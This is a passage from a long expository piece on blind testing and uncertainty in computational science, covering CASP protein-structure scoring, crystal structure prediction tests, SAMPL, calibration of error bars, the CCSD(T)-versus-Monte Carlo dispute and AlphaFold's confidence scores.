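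Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of around 20 is little better than chance, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the model is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct, and above 95, the model is as good as one built from experimental data.

The score covers only the protein's backbone and ignores the side chains, which often bind the drug. It also depends on the chosen distances. A stricter version, introduced in 2006, uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The model that scored 70 would score only 47.5 on this version if 10 percent of its amino acids were within half an ångström. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* points out that the score has no error bar, although proteins flex and their measured positions are uncertain. Two models a point or so apart may be equally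 good.

### Two decades of slow progress

The second round, in 1996, went somewhat better, but *The New York Times* still headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0". One assessor remarked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Over the next three rounds, predictions improved mainly for proteins of medium difficulty, because better search programs could find more distant relatives among the known structures. Methods based on the physics of folding had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not work for larger ones.

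According to Moult and colleagues, typical scores for proteins of middling difficulty roughly doubled between CASP1 and 2006. By then, the best model for most targets was also more accurate than any that could have been made from the single closest known structure, though often only slightly. Lupas and colleagues, who look at the best model for each target, say overall progress largely stalled from CASP5 in 2002 to CASP12 in 2016. *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021), from NIGMS, the US institute that funds CASP, reports that average accuracy rose in every round. Both could be true, since the average can rise when weaker groups adopt the leaders' methods.

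The standstill is evidence that the test worked. The field grew from 35 groups in 1994 to 253 in 2006, and without the test, the steady supply of new methods could easily have been mistaken for progress.

The plateau ended because of an idea that predictors had been testing since CASP began. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences, and if two positions tend to change together, the amino acids there may be touching. Enough of these contacts would determine the fold. For years this hardly worked, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear to be linked. Moult and colleagues wrote in 2007 that CASP still included a category for contacts because some predictors had faith in it, "although there is little sign of progress". From about 2010, new methods analyzed all pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. Neural networks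 then improved on these methods, and in 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold entered CASP for the first time.

### Which crystal will form?

Chemists set up a similar challenge for small molecules. The molecules of a compound can often pack into several crystal forms, called polymorphs, and a drug may dissolve much better in one form than in another. A manufacturer therefore wants to know whether a more stable form could turn up after the drug is on sale. To predict the crystal, a program generates a huge number of possible packings and ranks them by energy. Polymorphs typically differ by only a quarter to half a kilocalorie per mole, so even a method with chemical accuracy could rank them in the wrong order.

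The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which maintains the main database of small-molecule crystal structures, held the first blind test of crystal structure prediction in 1999. Participants receive a flat diagram of each molecule and usually have about a year to predict its crystal structure, which an experimenter has measured but not published. In the first five tests, they could submit only three official predictions per target. For the sixth, in 2014–15, an outside referee at Oxford chose the targets and held the answers so that the centre's own scientists could compete.

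In 2001 several groups correctly predicted the crystal structures of the two small, rigid molecules, but nobody predicted the structure of the flexible one. Almost nobody predicted the structure of the flexible molecule in the third test either. In 2007 Marcus Neumann, Frank Leusen and John Kendrick correctly predicted all four target structures with their first choices. They ranked the candidate structures using density functional theory with a correction for dispersion, which B3LYP lacked.

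A method with a one-in-three chance on each target, which would have been a good record at the time, would get all four right by luck about once in 81 attempts. Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues (2024) report in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* that the method was soon applied to the targets of the first three tests as well, and ranked eight of the ten experimental structures first. It had therefore done at least as well blind as it did on known answers. In the sixth test, the same team generated every target structure except one, which may have been disordered.

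Other groups took up the approach. Only two entries used density functional theory on the whole crystal in 2010, compared with 12 of the 25 in the sixth test. *Report on the sixth blind test of organic crystal structure prediction methods* (Reilly, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) counts 36 successes in 70 attempts to include the experimental structure in a list of up to 100, against about 24 in 68 in the previous test. The improvement is more impressive because the newer targets were harder, but less so because some groups in 2010 had not submitted long lists.

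The sixth test also had some plain failures. One target was a former drug candidate with five known polymorphs. Experiments showed that form A was the most stable at 257 kelvin and form D at 293 kelvin. But when the groups calculated the energies of all five after the test, most methods favoured form B or C. More computing did not guarantee a better answer. For the simplest molecule, a few groups found the right crystal in under 200 processor hours, while several much more elaborate calculations missed it.

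Reilly and colleagues give an example of how much it helps to know the experimental conditions. One team simulated a crystal at 300 kelvin, and its prediction differed from the measured structure by 0.187 ångströms. After the test, the organisers disclosed that the structure had been measured at 150 kelvin. A new simulation at that temperature reduced the difference to 0.140 ångströms, better than any of the blind entries. The second simulation was a fair use of the method, but a reader who saw only that result would have overestimated what the method could do without knowing the measurement temperature.

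### The seventh crystal test

The seventh test ran from October 2020 to June 2022 and had seven targets, including a copper compound and a drug-like molecule with eleven rotatable bonds. This time the organisers tested generating and ranking structures separately, first asking for up to 1,500 possible structures per target and later giving every group the same structures to rank.

One group generated the correct structures for all seven targets, and another did so for six. But many groups found few or none, and Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in the companion paper on structure generation, call the overlap between the structures from most methods "strikingly small". Two thorough searches for the same target should find many of the same structures, so a small overlap suggests that at least one search missed many. The two best groups agreed much more. On average, 75 percent of the structures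 near the top of one group's list appeared somewhere in the other's. But the two groups used similar methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that their searches were thorough.

In the ranking phase, three groups' results agreed very well with experiment for every target except the drug-like molecule. All three used density functional theory with dispersion corrections and allowed for the effect of temperature. This is strong evidence for the method, but the first phase of the challenge alone took more than 46 million processor-core hours, or over 5,000 years on a single core.

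The organisers also had problems running the test. Someone independently published the structure of the copper compound while the test was under way, so predictions for that target were no longer blind. For another target, the program that compared predictions with the experimental crystal at first found only one near match because it had hit an internal limit on the number of comparisons. After the organisers fixed this, the comparison showed that six groups had generated the structure.

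### Dissolving and binding

Scientists at Stanford University and the software company OpenEye started SAMPL, the Statistical Assessment of the Modeling of Proteins and Ligands, to test predictions of energies, which are closer to what a drug designer wants to know. In early rounds, participants predicted hydration energies, the change in free energy when a molecule moves from a gas into water. Later, they also predicted binding energies, which measure how tightly one molecule holds another.

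As in CASP, participants see the measurements only after they submit their predictions. Ellingson, Geballe and colleagues (2014) explain in *Efficient calculation of SAMPL4 hydration free energies* that this was needed because experimenters rarely publish new hydration energies. Almost every study therefore tested its method on the same old values, and developers could easily fit their parameters to them. *Resolving the problem of trapped water in binding cavities* adds that the published record would look too good even if every study were careful, because journals prefer to publish successes.

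*Quantum–mechanical property prediction of solvated drug molecules* reviews a decade of the SAMPL challenges. The first two rounds dealt with hydration energies, and the next with molecules that can shift a hydrogen atom between positions in water. SAMPL3 and SAMPL4 added small ring- or cup-shaped "host" molecules that hold a "guest" inside them, a simplified version of a drug in a protein. In SAMPL5, participants predicted how a drug-like molecule divides between water and cyclohexane, an oily liquid. Their predictions were much worse than those for hydration energies. The new problem had more sources of error because it involved two liquids instead of one and a molecule could also gain or lose a charge in the water.

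Blind predictions of how drugs bind to proteins were disappointing too. *Resolving the problem of trapped water in binding cavities* notes that the best results often came from empirical scoring functions, quick formulas fitted to known cases, rather than from detailed simulations. *ABCG2*, a paper on a newer way to assign charges to atoms, reports that no entry in SAMPL or a related series of drug-design challenges has come close to predicting this binding with an average error of 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of 2 kilocalories per mole means the predicted binding strength is off by a factor of about 29.

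The hosts in host–guest tests are small and fairly rigid, so a simulation can cover their possible arrangements much more thoroughly than those of a protein. If a method fails on a host–guest test, the cause is probably its description of the forces, whereas a failure on a protein could have many causes.

### How far to trust a blind result

A good blind result rules out the main reason to doubt a good result on known data, which is that the developers may have fitted the method to the answers. Krzysztof Fidelis, one of CASP's founders, told NIGMS that the challenge's impact was "essentially bringing rigor into the field". Researchers have since set up similar tests for predicting how proteins bind to one another and what they do in the cell, and mathematicians have begun to try AI systems on sealed problems.

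The most obvious weakness of these challenges is the small number of targets. CASP4 had 43, and statistical tests could not separate the top eight methods. The crystal tests have had three to seven, so one lucky or unlucky prediction can change a group's standing. Results from several rounds are better evidence, but the methods change between rounds.

The targets also depend on what experimenters have available. Organisers of the crystal tests struggled to find unpublished structures of small, rigid molecules and eventually dropped the category. For the sixth test they excluded crystals with known disorder, which are common in practice. CASP has a different bias. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that CASP targets are on average harder than a randomly chosen, newly solved protein, so scores may understate how well a method does in everyday use.

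The experimental answers used to judge predictions were sometimes wrong or incomplete. In the sixth crystal test, the organisers told participants that one target was a co-crystal, in which both molecules are neutral. Later measurements showed that the molecules shared a hydrogen atom, which spent about 58 percent of its time on one and 42 percent on the other, so the crystal was partly a salt. Some groups had predicted salts. In the seventh, a participating group found a mistake in the experimenters' room-temperature structure of the drug-like molecule and worked out a better one. That molecule also has at least eight forms without water or solvent in them, and experimenters have solved the structures of only two, so a prediction that counts as wrong today may match one of the others.

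Competition also encourages teams to work towards the score. By 2000, many CASP teams were combining several existing techniques to get the best result, and their approaches had begun to converge. In a parallel contest for automatic methods, programs that pooled other programs' predictions beat the best single program by about 30 percent. Combining methods was useful to biologists but taught them little about why proteins fold as they do. In 2004 the organisers set aside a day of the CASP meeting for promising new methods, but it was not a success, and one predictor complained about having to listen to "talks about things that don't work". CASP mainly guards against teams working only for the score by letting assessors add their own measures. In 2006 one assessor tested whether the models were good enough to help crystallographers solve a structure from X-ray data, which is hard to achieve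 just by tuning predictions to raise a score.

A blind test may also reflect the team's skill more than the program's accuracy. In the early crystal tests, some groups used "chemical intuition" to choose their three official predictions, and a company that buys the software does not get that intuition. CASP therefore also tests automatic servers, which must respond within 48 hours without human help. The servers were far behind the best human teams in the 1990s but had nearly caught up by 2006, although the human teams could see the servers' answers and usually started from them.

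Finally, somebody has to measure the answer soon after the predictions are in. Crystallographers can do that for a protein that forms good crystals, but no laboratory can measure the energy at the top of a reaction barrier, so chemists who calculate it have to estimate their errors some other way.

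## Error bars where no experiment exists, 2000–2026

When chemists calculate a reaction barrier that no laboratory can measure, they usually quote the method's mean absolute error on a test set. That figure is an average over molecules with known answers, but they need to know how far off this particular barrier could be.

Even if the new molecule closely resembles the old ones, the average error understates how far off a prediction could be. If a method's errors follow a bell curve, about 42 percent of them are larger than the mean absolute error, and an interval containing 95 percent of them must extend about two and a half times that error on either side. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, adds that real errors usually include more extreme values than a bell curve does.

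A density functional's average error on a test set can be nearly useless for judging its error on an unusual molecule. *Understanding DFT uncertainties for more reliable reactivity predictions* (2025) examines a few organic reactions for which modern, widely used functionals disagree by about 8 to 13 kilocalories per mole. If two functionals differ by 8, at least one of them is off by 4 or more, even if its average error on the test set was small.

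The scatter in repeated measurements gives some idea of their uncertainty, but repeating a quantum chemical calculation gives the same number with the same error. More reference data help only partly. Pernot points out that they reduce the uncertainty in a method's fitted parameters, but not the error from an approximate functional or a small basis set, which is often the largest.

### When an error bar is a good one

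Error bars are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as their stated confidence implies. Suppose a chemist reports 100 intervals at 95 percent confidence, and later work shows that 80 contain the true value. About 95 should have, and luck would rarely change that count by more than four or five, so the method is overconfident and its intervals are too narrow. If all 100 contained the true value, the intervals would probably be too wide.

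Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. Meteorologists, who developed many of these tests, therefore also look for sharpness, which means the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated. (The same tests apply to the confidence scores that AlphaFold attaches to its structures.)

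### Approaching the exact answer in steps

Where a method can be improved step by step, the size of the last steps suggests how far there is to go. Chemists number the standard basis sets by size, n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the error in the correlation energy shrinks roughly as 1/n³. Two calculations are then enough to estimate the result for an infinitely large basis set:

E(∞) ≈ [n³E(n) − (n − 1)³E(n − 1)] / [n³ − (n − 1)³]

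If correlation contributes 10.0 kilocalories per mole to a binding energy with n = 4 and 10.5 with n = 5, the estimate is (125 × 10.5 − 64 × 10.0) / 61, or about 11.0. Other extrapolation formulas give slightly different answers. The Feller–Peterson–Dixon method, which Pernot describes, uses five such formulas and takes half the spread of their results as the uncertainty. It then adds the uncertainties from its corrections as though all the errors had the same sign, which should make the total uncertainty conservative.

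Chemists can also use higher orders of coupled cluster theory. CCSD(T) only estimates the effect of three-electron jumps. The next step treats these in full, and the one after that estimates the effect of four-electron jumps. *High-performance parallel implementation of high-order coupled-cluster theories* (2026) reports both steps for pairs of flat molecules. For two benzene molecules, the first step weakens the attraction by about 0.12 kilocalories per mole and the second strengthens it by 0.07. For two molecules of naphthalene, which has two fused rings, the figures are 0.32 and 0.19.

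The two corrections partly cancel, so CCSD(T) is more accurate than its omissions suggest, and applying only the first correction would move the result further from the best value. The corrections also grow with the size of the molecule. But the computing time for a full treatment of three-electron jumps scales as the eighth power of that size, so the molecules that most need the check are too large for anyone to run it.

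### Checking one number against its neighbours

Reactions link the energies of different substances, so checking whether those energies are consistent offers another test of their accuracy. In the early 2000s Branko Ruscic and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory began to build the Active Thermochemical Tables on this principle. Traditional tables were built one substance at a time, so an error in an early entry passed into later ones. The Active Thermochemical Tables instead store measured and calculated reaction energies, and a program solves for the energies of all the substances at once.

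Suppose turning substance A into B takes 10.0 kilocalories per mole, B into C takes 20.0, and A directly into C takes 31.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.5 at 95 percent confidence. Both routes from A to C must take the same energy, but these values differ by 1.5. The combined uncertainty is only about 0.9 (0.5 × √3), so at least one of the three error bars is probably too small, though these values aren't enough to identify which. If another route through substance D gives 30.2, the direct value of 31.5 becomes suspect. The program widens the error bar of the least consistent entry and solves the network again, repeating this until the remaining conflicts are within the error bars.

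When many independent routes through the network lead to a substance, its value can have a smaller uncertainty than any single measurement of it, but a value that depends on one route cannot be cross-checked this way. The network also cannot reveal a flaw that several entries share, a particular concern when they come from the same kind of calculation.

### Ensembles and repeated runs

Density functional theory has no series of steps that leads to the exact answer, so its users need another way to estimate error. A family of functionals called BEEF, for Bayesian error estimation functional, comes with a built-in error bar. Its developers fit the adjustable numbers in the functional to reference data and work out the range of values that fit about equally well. This range is too narrow, because adding data shrinks it without correcting the functional's mathematical form, so they widen it until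 the average spread of the predictions matches the size of the errors on the reference data. For a new material, the program calculates the energy with many functionals drawn from the widened range, and the spread of those energies is the error bar.

The ensemble has an advantage over an average error because every functional in it calculates both sides of a reaction, so an error common to both sides cancels and the error bar shrinks.

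Molecular dynamics simulations need repeating because two runs that start with slightly different velocities soon follow completely different paths, so each run is a single sample from many possible ones. A researcher can start, say, 25 copies with different velocities or arrangements. If their binding energies have a standard deviation of 1.5 kilocalories per mole, the uncertainty in the average is 1.5/√25, or 0.3. Unlike block averaging, repeating the simulation can also reveal a state that one run missed. But all 25 copies use the same force field, so if it makes the binding too strong, they will all be wrong in the same direction and the spread between them won't reveal the error.

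### How often the error bars were right

In 2022 Pernot wrote that, apart from the BEEF family, no electronic structure method in the popular programs came with an uncertainty. But some researchers had published their own error bars, and Pernot checked several sets against reference values.

| Predictions | Number | How the error bars did |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrational energies of molecules at rest | 99 | 92 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the reference value |
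| Reaction rates | 212 | 211 of the 95 percent intervals contained it |
| Energies to split molecules into atoms (Feller–Peterson–Dixon) | 102 | About right overall, with three clear misses |
| Heats of formation (BEEF) | 257 | Small error bars too small, large ones too large |

The intervals for the reaction rates were too wide. The 95 percent intervals for the vibrational energies seem about right overall, since they covered 92 percent of 99 cases and chance could explain the difference. But when Pernot sorted these molecules by the size of their error bars, coverage rose from about 84 percent among the smallest to 100 percent among the largest. Anyone who used only the predictions with the smallest error bars would therefore have been relying on error bars that were too small.

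BEEF had the same fault to a greater degree. Typical errors were more than 1.7 times the stated uncertainty where that uncertainty was smallest, but only about 0.7 times where it was largest. Its developers had matched the spread to the errors on average, so the error bar for any particular material could still be wrong. These data sets are small, and Pernot chose them partly because they were available, so they are not a fair sample of the field. But they do show that a single overall coverage figure is too weak a test.

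### Forty methods and seventy-one crystals

An error bar for the physical theory is of little use if the program adds an unknown error. Solid-state physicists had many programs for density functional theory, each representing the electrons differently, and for years nobody compared them systematically.

Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues (2012), in *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions*, proposed a measure called Δ. Each program calculates the energy of the same crystal at a series of volumes close to its natural one. The curves are then lined up at their lowest points, and Δ is the root-mean-square gap between them:

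Δ = √[ (1/w) ∫ (E₁(V) − E₂(V))² dV ]

where E₁ and E₂ are the two programs' energies per atom and w is the width of the range of volumes. Two popular programs, VASP and GPAW, differed from a more exact one, WIEN2k, by average Δ values of 1.9 and 3.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, or about 0.04 and 0.08 kilocalories per mole.

A much larger group, Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, then used Δ to compare 15 programs and 40 ways of setting them up. They tested 71 crystals, each made of a single element, using a functional called PBE throughout. They concluded in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (2016) that recent methods differ from one another about as much as high-precision experiments do, while older ones agree less well. Bosoni, Beal and colleagues reported in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (2023)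 that the main programs had not agreed like this a decade earlier.

In a study published in 2024, Bosoni's team extended the test to 960 crystals, with four pure crystals and six oxides for every element from hydrogen to curium. Most of these crystals are not stable in nature, but that does not matter for checking whether two programs get the same answer. Two programs that treat every electron explicitly, FLEUR and WIEN2k, supplied the reference values. The team then tested nine approaches that save time by replacing the inner electrons of each atom with an approximate force, and used the results to improve some of those approximations. Software automatically set the parameters and ran the thousands of calculations so that others could repeat them.

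Such agreement is strong evidence that the programs solve the PBE equations correctly, because independent teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake. The evidence is slightly weaker for FLEUR and WIEN2k, which use the same mathematical method and could share its faults. It also applies only to what the teams tested. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) warns against assuming the same agreement for functionals that mix in Hartree–Fock exchange, because these need further numerical approximations. It begins a separate test of such functionals with four programs and 20 compounds.

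The comparison cannot show that PBE describes real materials accurately. PBE leaves out dispersion, so even if all fifteen programs implemented it without error, they would calculate far too weak a binding between the layers of graphite. Bosoni and colleagues say explicitly that their study attempts verification, not validation.

### Two gold standards in conflict

Agreement between different *methods* is better evidence, because methods with different approximations should fail in different ways. For the weak attraction between molecules, chemists trusted two methods as references: CCSD(T), which many call the gold standard of quantum chemistry, and diffusion Monte Carlo, a form of quantum Monte Carlo.

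Diffusion Monte Carlo represents the wave function by many "walkers", each of which is a complete arrangement of all the electrons. The walkers move at random, and those in high-energy arrangements tend to disappear while those in low-energy arrangements tend to multiply, until the population settles into the state of lowest energy. A population of walkers can represent only positive numbers, but a wave function for electrons is positive in some regions and negative in others. The usual remedy is to take the boundary between these regions, called the nodal surface, from a less computationally demanding calculation and prevent the walkers from crossing it. The method would then give the exact energy, apart from statistical noise, if the boundary were right, but an error in the boundary makes the energy too high.

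The two methods agreed well for small molecules. Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021) then applied both to larger ones in *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, using up to about a million processor-core hours for each. The table gives some of their binding energies in kilocalories per mole. The last column is the smallest gap between the two values that their error bars allow.

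| Molecules bound together | Atoms | CCSD(T) | Diffusion Monte Carlo | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stacked benzenes | 24 | 2.67 ± 0.07 | 2.38 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Two long hydrocarbon chains | 112 | 11.0 ± 0.2 | 11.4 ± 0.8 | 0 |
| Two coronenes (flakes of seven fused rings) | 72 | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A larger flake and a DNA base pair | 101 | 28.7 ± 1.0 | 24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
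| A buckyball inside a carbon ring | 132 | 41.7 ± 1.7 | 31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

The two long chains have more atoms than the coronenes and show no conflict, so size alone does not explain the disagreement. For the buckyball, the central values differ by 10.6 kilocalories per mole, so at least one reference method is wrong by more than 5, several times its stated uncertainty. The CCSD(T) error bars covered the basis set and a shortcut that ignores weak correlation between distant electrons, while the Monte Carlo error bars covered statistical noise. Neither included the error from the approximation that defines the method. The team tried to estimate those errors separately, and their estimates were about a tenth of the gap.

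The conflict between CCSD(T) and Monte Carlo affects even people who use neither method. Al-Hamdani and colleagues also tested two density functional methods with different corrections for dispersion. One agreed with CCSD(T) and the other with Monte Carlo, so a chemist who had only one of these references would have been too confident about which density functional method was better.

### The missing screening

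In *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*, Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2025) attributed the discrepancies to CCSD(T). When some electrons shift, others rearrange and partly screen the effect. CCSD(T)'s estimate of three-electron jumps leaves out a term that describes this screening. The term is small in small molecules, but in large flat ones, whose electrons shift easily, omitting it makes the calculated attraction too strong. In a metal, where electrons move freely, CCSD(T) gives an infinite correlation energy.

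The team first repeated the CCSD(T) calculation for the coronene pair without the shortcut for distant electrons and with a different kind of basis set. They got a binding energy of 21.1 ± 0.5, close to the earlier 20.6, so neither the shortcut nor the basis set was the main cause of the disagreement with Monte Carlo. They then used CCSD(cT), a variant that includes the missing term, and got 19.3 ± 0.5. That is still 1.2 above the Monte Carlo value of 18.1 ± 0.8, but the two ranges now just overlap.

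The buckyball and ring were too large for this calculation, so the team estimated the correction from a straight-line trend across smaller complexes and got 36.9 ± 2.3 kilocalories per mole. This closes about half of the original gap of 10.6, but the remaining gap still exceeds the error bars by about 2. The team also had only one Monte Carlo value to compare it with. TU Wien, the team's university, nevertheless announced that its researchers had resolved the discrepancy and that the gold standard was the source of the error.

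Other chemists were not convinced. CCSD(cT) approximates a full treatment of three-electron jumps but leaves out four-electron jumps, which tend to shift the energy in the opposite direction, as they do for benzene and naphthalene. *On the applicability of CCSD(T) for dispersion interactions in large conjugated systems* (2024) had already used a simplified model of these systems to argue that CCSD(T) stays close to the results of higher-order theory, and that stopping at a full treatment of three-electron jumps gives an unreliable benchmark.

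Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026), in *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, estimated each step for the coronene pair. Their CCSD(T) value is 20.7 kilocalories per mole. Treating three-electron jumps in full lowers it to 18.9, near the Monte Carlo result, but adding four-electron jumps raises it to 19.9. By this estimate, CCSD(T) accounts for about 0.8 of the disagreement. They think the remaining 1.8 is probably due to Monte Carlo's fixed boundary. One weakness of their estimate is that nobody could run the highest-order calculations on coronene, so they scaled the corrections from a pair of hexacene molecules, which are strips of six fused rings.

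In *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion about the boundary on 12 smaller pairs of molecules by letting the program improve the boundary instead of fixing it in advance. For six pairs held together by hydrogen bonds, the average disagreement with CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kilocalories per mole, so the error there had been in the Monte Carlo results. *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo* (2025) had reached the same conclusion about hydrogen bonds. For the pairs held together mainly by dispersion, improving the boundary made almost no difference. The Monte Carlo binding energy of two stacked benzenes went from 2.40 to 2.33 kilocalories per mole, compared with 2.70 from CCSD(T).

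That result is evidence against Fishman's explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the program could improve the boundary only in limited ways and the molecules were much smaller than coronene. Nakano and colleagues call the cause of the remaining disagreement an open question, and in November 2026 *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* still referred to an "ongoing controversy" over these molecules. It now seems most likely that both methods are somewhat wrong for large flat molecules, with CCSD(T) binding them too strongly and Monte Carlo too weakly.

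If the gold standard is failing, Mata asked in Bunsen-Magazin, "where do we get our references from?" He proposed measuring more molecules and having theorists submit blind predictions first. He and his colleagues have done this for the rates at which certain iron compounds react with alcohols. But the complexes in this dispute are difficult to measure, and the measurements have large uncertainties of their own. Chemists have at least learned from the disagreement which molecules to worry about, which they would not have learned from either method's error bars.

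### Error bars for a neural network

Single predictions from neural networks raise the same problem, with far more fitted numbers. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects its output. Wouter Edeling, who works at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, had examined CovidSim with Peter Coveney. They could vary that model's important inputs directly. But a network may have millions of weights, none with a physical meaning that would suggest a plausible range.

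Their method relies on the fact that training fixes some combinations of weights much more firmly than others. Imagine the network's error on its training data as a landscape, with the trained weights at the bottom of a valley. In some directions the ground rises steeply, so even a small change in the weights spoils the fit. In most directions it is nearly flat. The method works as follows:

1. Find the few steepest directions at the trained weights.
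2. Work out how far the weights could plausibly move in each of these directions.
3. Draw many random sets of weights within those limits, run the network with each set, and take the middle 90 percent of the outputs as the interval.
4. Check the intervals against data held back from training. If they contain fewer than 90 percent of the true values, add the next steepest direction and repeat.

For the second step, the variance in a direction of steepness λ is

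σ² = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²)

where σ₀ is the spread the weights would have before any data, and β sets how strongly the data count. A table of the steepness in every combination of directions would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The program never builds it, and instead finds the steepest directions by repeatedly running the network forwards and backwards.

The choice of β mattered most. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so the plausible range for the weights shrinks as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney found that this made the steep directions so narrow that the method had to include many flat ones to reach 90 percent, and changes in the flat directions distorted the predictions. They therefore left the number of examples out of β.

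They tested the method on three networks. The smallest had 2,701 weights and learned a wavy curve from noisy points. At that size they could build the full table and confirm that their shortcut gave the same steepest directions. With 50 training points, their method needed two directions to reach 90 percent coverage and the standard method needed 31. With 1,000 points, theirs still needed two, while the standard method needed 43 and gave much worse predictions.

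The second network had about a million weights and predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough to reach 90 percent coverage, but with the standard choice of β, intervals labelled 90 percent contained only about 60 percent of the true values even with 50 directions. A thousandth of the weights accounted for about 95 percent of the network's sensitivity, much as 19 inputs dominated CovidSim.

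The third network, with about 1.6 million weights, writes new molecules as strings of characters. The method did not produce error bars that anyone could check for this network, and Edeling and Coveney describe their work on it as a study of sensitivity only. The original network wrote 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. With their choice of β, this fell to 6,863 when they varied the weights along one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. With three, the network also began to write very long and implausible molecules.

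The coverage figures for the first two networks are also weaker evidence of calibration than they look, because the method adds directions until the intervals cover 90 percent of the held-back data. A proper test would use fresh data. Like BEEF, the method adjusts a spread to match errors on average, and BEEF's record suggests checking whether the narrowest intervals are as reliable as the widest.

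The method also samples only networks close to one trained network. A network trained from a different starting point might fit the same data equally well but give different predictions, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty. They also don't account for gaps in the training data. If every concrete specimen came from one climate, all the sampled networks could be wrong about another, much as 25 simulations with the same faulty force field would all be wrong. Highfield stresses that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. As a next step, Edeling and Coveney suggest applying it to language models that have had extra training for a particular task, because such training often makes them overconfident.

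## AlphaFold and its successors under blind testing, 2018–2026

When DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP in 2018, the organisers had already run twelve rounds of blind tests. Biologists therefore had a way to judge a neural network by its predictions alone, and 24 years of results from other methods to compare it with.

The first AlphaFold, like many of its rivals, started from positions that tend to change together in related proteins. Most networks of the time used these to predict which pairs of amino acids touch. AlphaFold predicted a probability for each possible distance between every pair, then adjusted the chain to fit those predictions as closely as possible. In CASP13, 43 of the protein segments had no useful relative among the known structures. AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of them, and its median GDT_TS was 58.9, against 52.5 for the next group. AlphaFold won clearly,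 but its typical model of a hard protein got little more than the overall fold right.

DeepMind then rebuilt the system. AlphaFold 2, its entry for CASP14 in 2020, works as follows:

1. Search public databases for related sequences and line them up.
2. Set up two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and use each table repeatedly to update the other.
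3. Turn the result into three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms.
4. Feed the structure back in and repeat the process a few times.

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all the targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. Its typical backbone error, excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein, was about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's error was 2.8 ångströms.

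### Why biologists accepted it

DeepMind's researchers could describe every layer of the network, but nobody could follow how it arrived at a particular fold. It does not seem to imitate the way real proteins fold. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared experiments on protein folding with the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce. The programs predicted the folding pathway less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length.

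Biologists nevertheless accepted the predictions within months, because they could rule out the usual reasons for distrust without understanding the network. The sealed targets made it very unlikely that DeepMind had fitted its program to the answers, and impossible for one target, whose structure nobody had solved. Andrei Lupas, who was assessing the most accurate models that year, had spent about ten years trying to solve this structure, which belonged to a membrane protein. His team had X-ray data from crystals, but a detector records only the strength of each scattered beam, and the calculation also needs the beams' phases (how their crests line up). An approximate model can supply the missing phases if it is accurate to an ångström or two, whereas a wrong model gives noise. With AlphaFold's model, the team solved the structure in about half an hour, and the X-ray data provided an independent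 check on the prediction.

The assessors had no stake in the result either. While scoring, they knew only that "group 427" was far ahead of everyone else.

For the next seven months, outsiders had little more than DeepMind's outline of the method. David Baker's group in Seattle used it to build a similar network, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Gill and Pople had once reproduced Becke's results with their own program in much the same way. Both teams published their protein-folding methods and code in July 2021. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures, covering nearly every human protein. Any experimenter who solved a new structure could now compare it with the prediction, so blind testing continued in laboratories that had never taken part in CASP.

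These conditions have not always held since. In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules, without releasing its code. Many scientists protested, and the company released the code for academic use six months later. The forum user boboviz relayed a report by the news site STAT in July 2025 that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about a year. Assessors still may not compete in what they judge, but a contest that depends on money from its most successful entrant is in an awkward position. CASP's rule of publishing every prediction therefore matters more.

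### What the confidence scores mean

AlphaFold estimates the error in its own predicted structures. One of these estimates, pLDDT, gives each amino acid a number from 0 to 100. It predicts a score called lDDT, which assessors can calculate once they know the true structure. They take the distances from an amino acid to its neighbours, find the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. The network learned to predict this score during training. Users treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence. A value below 50 often means that the stretch has no fixed shape.

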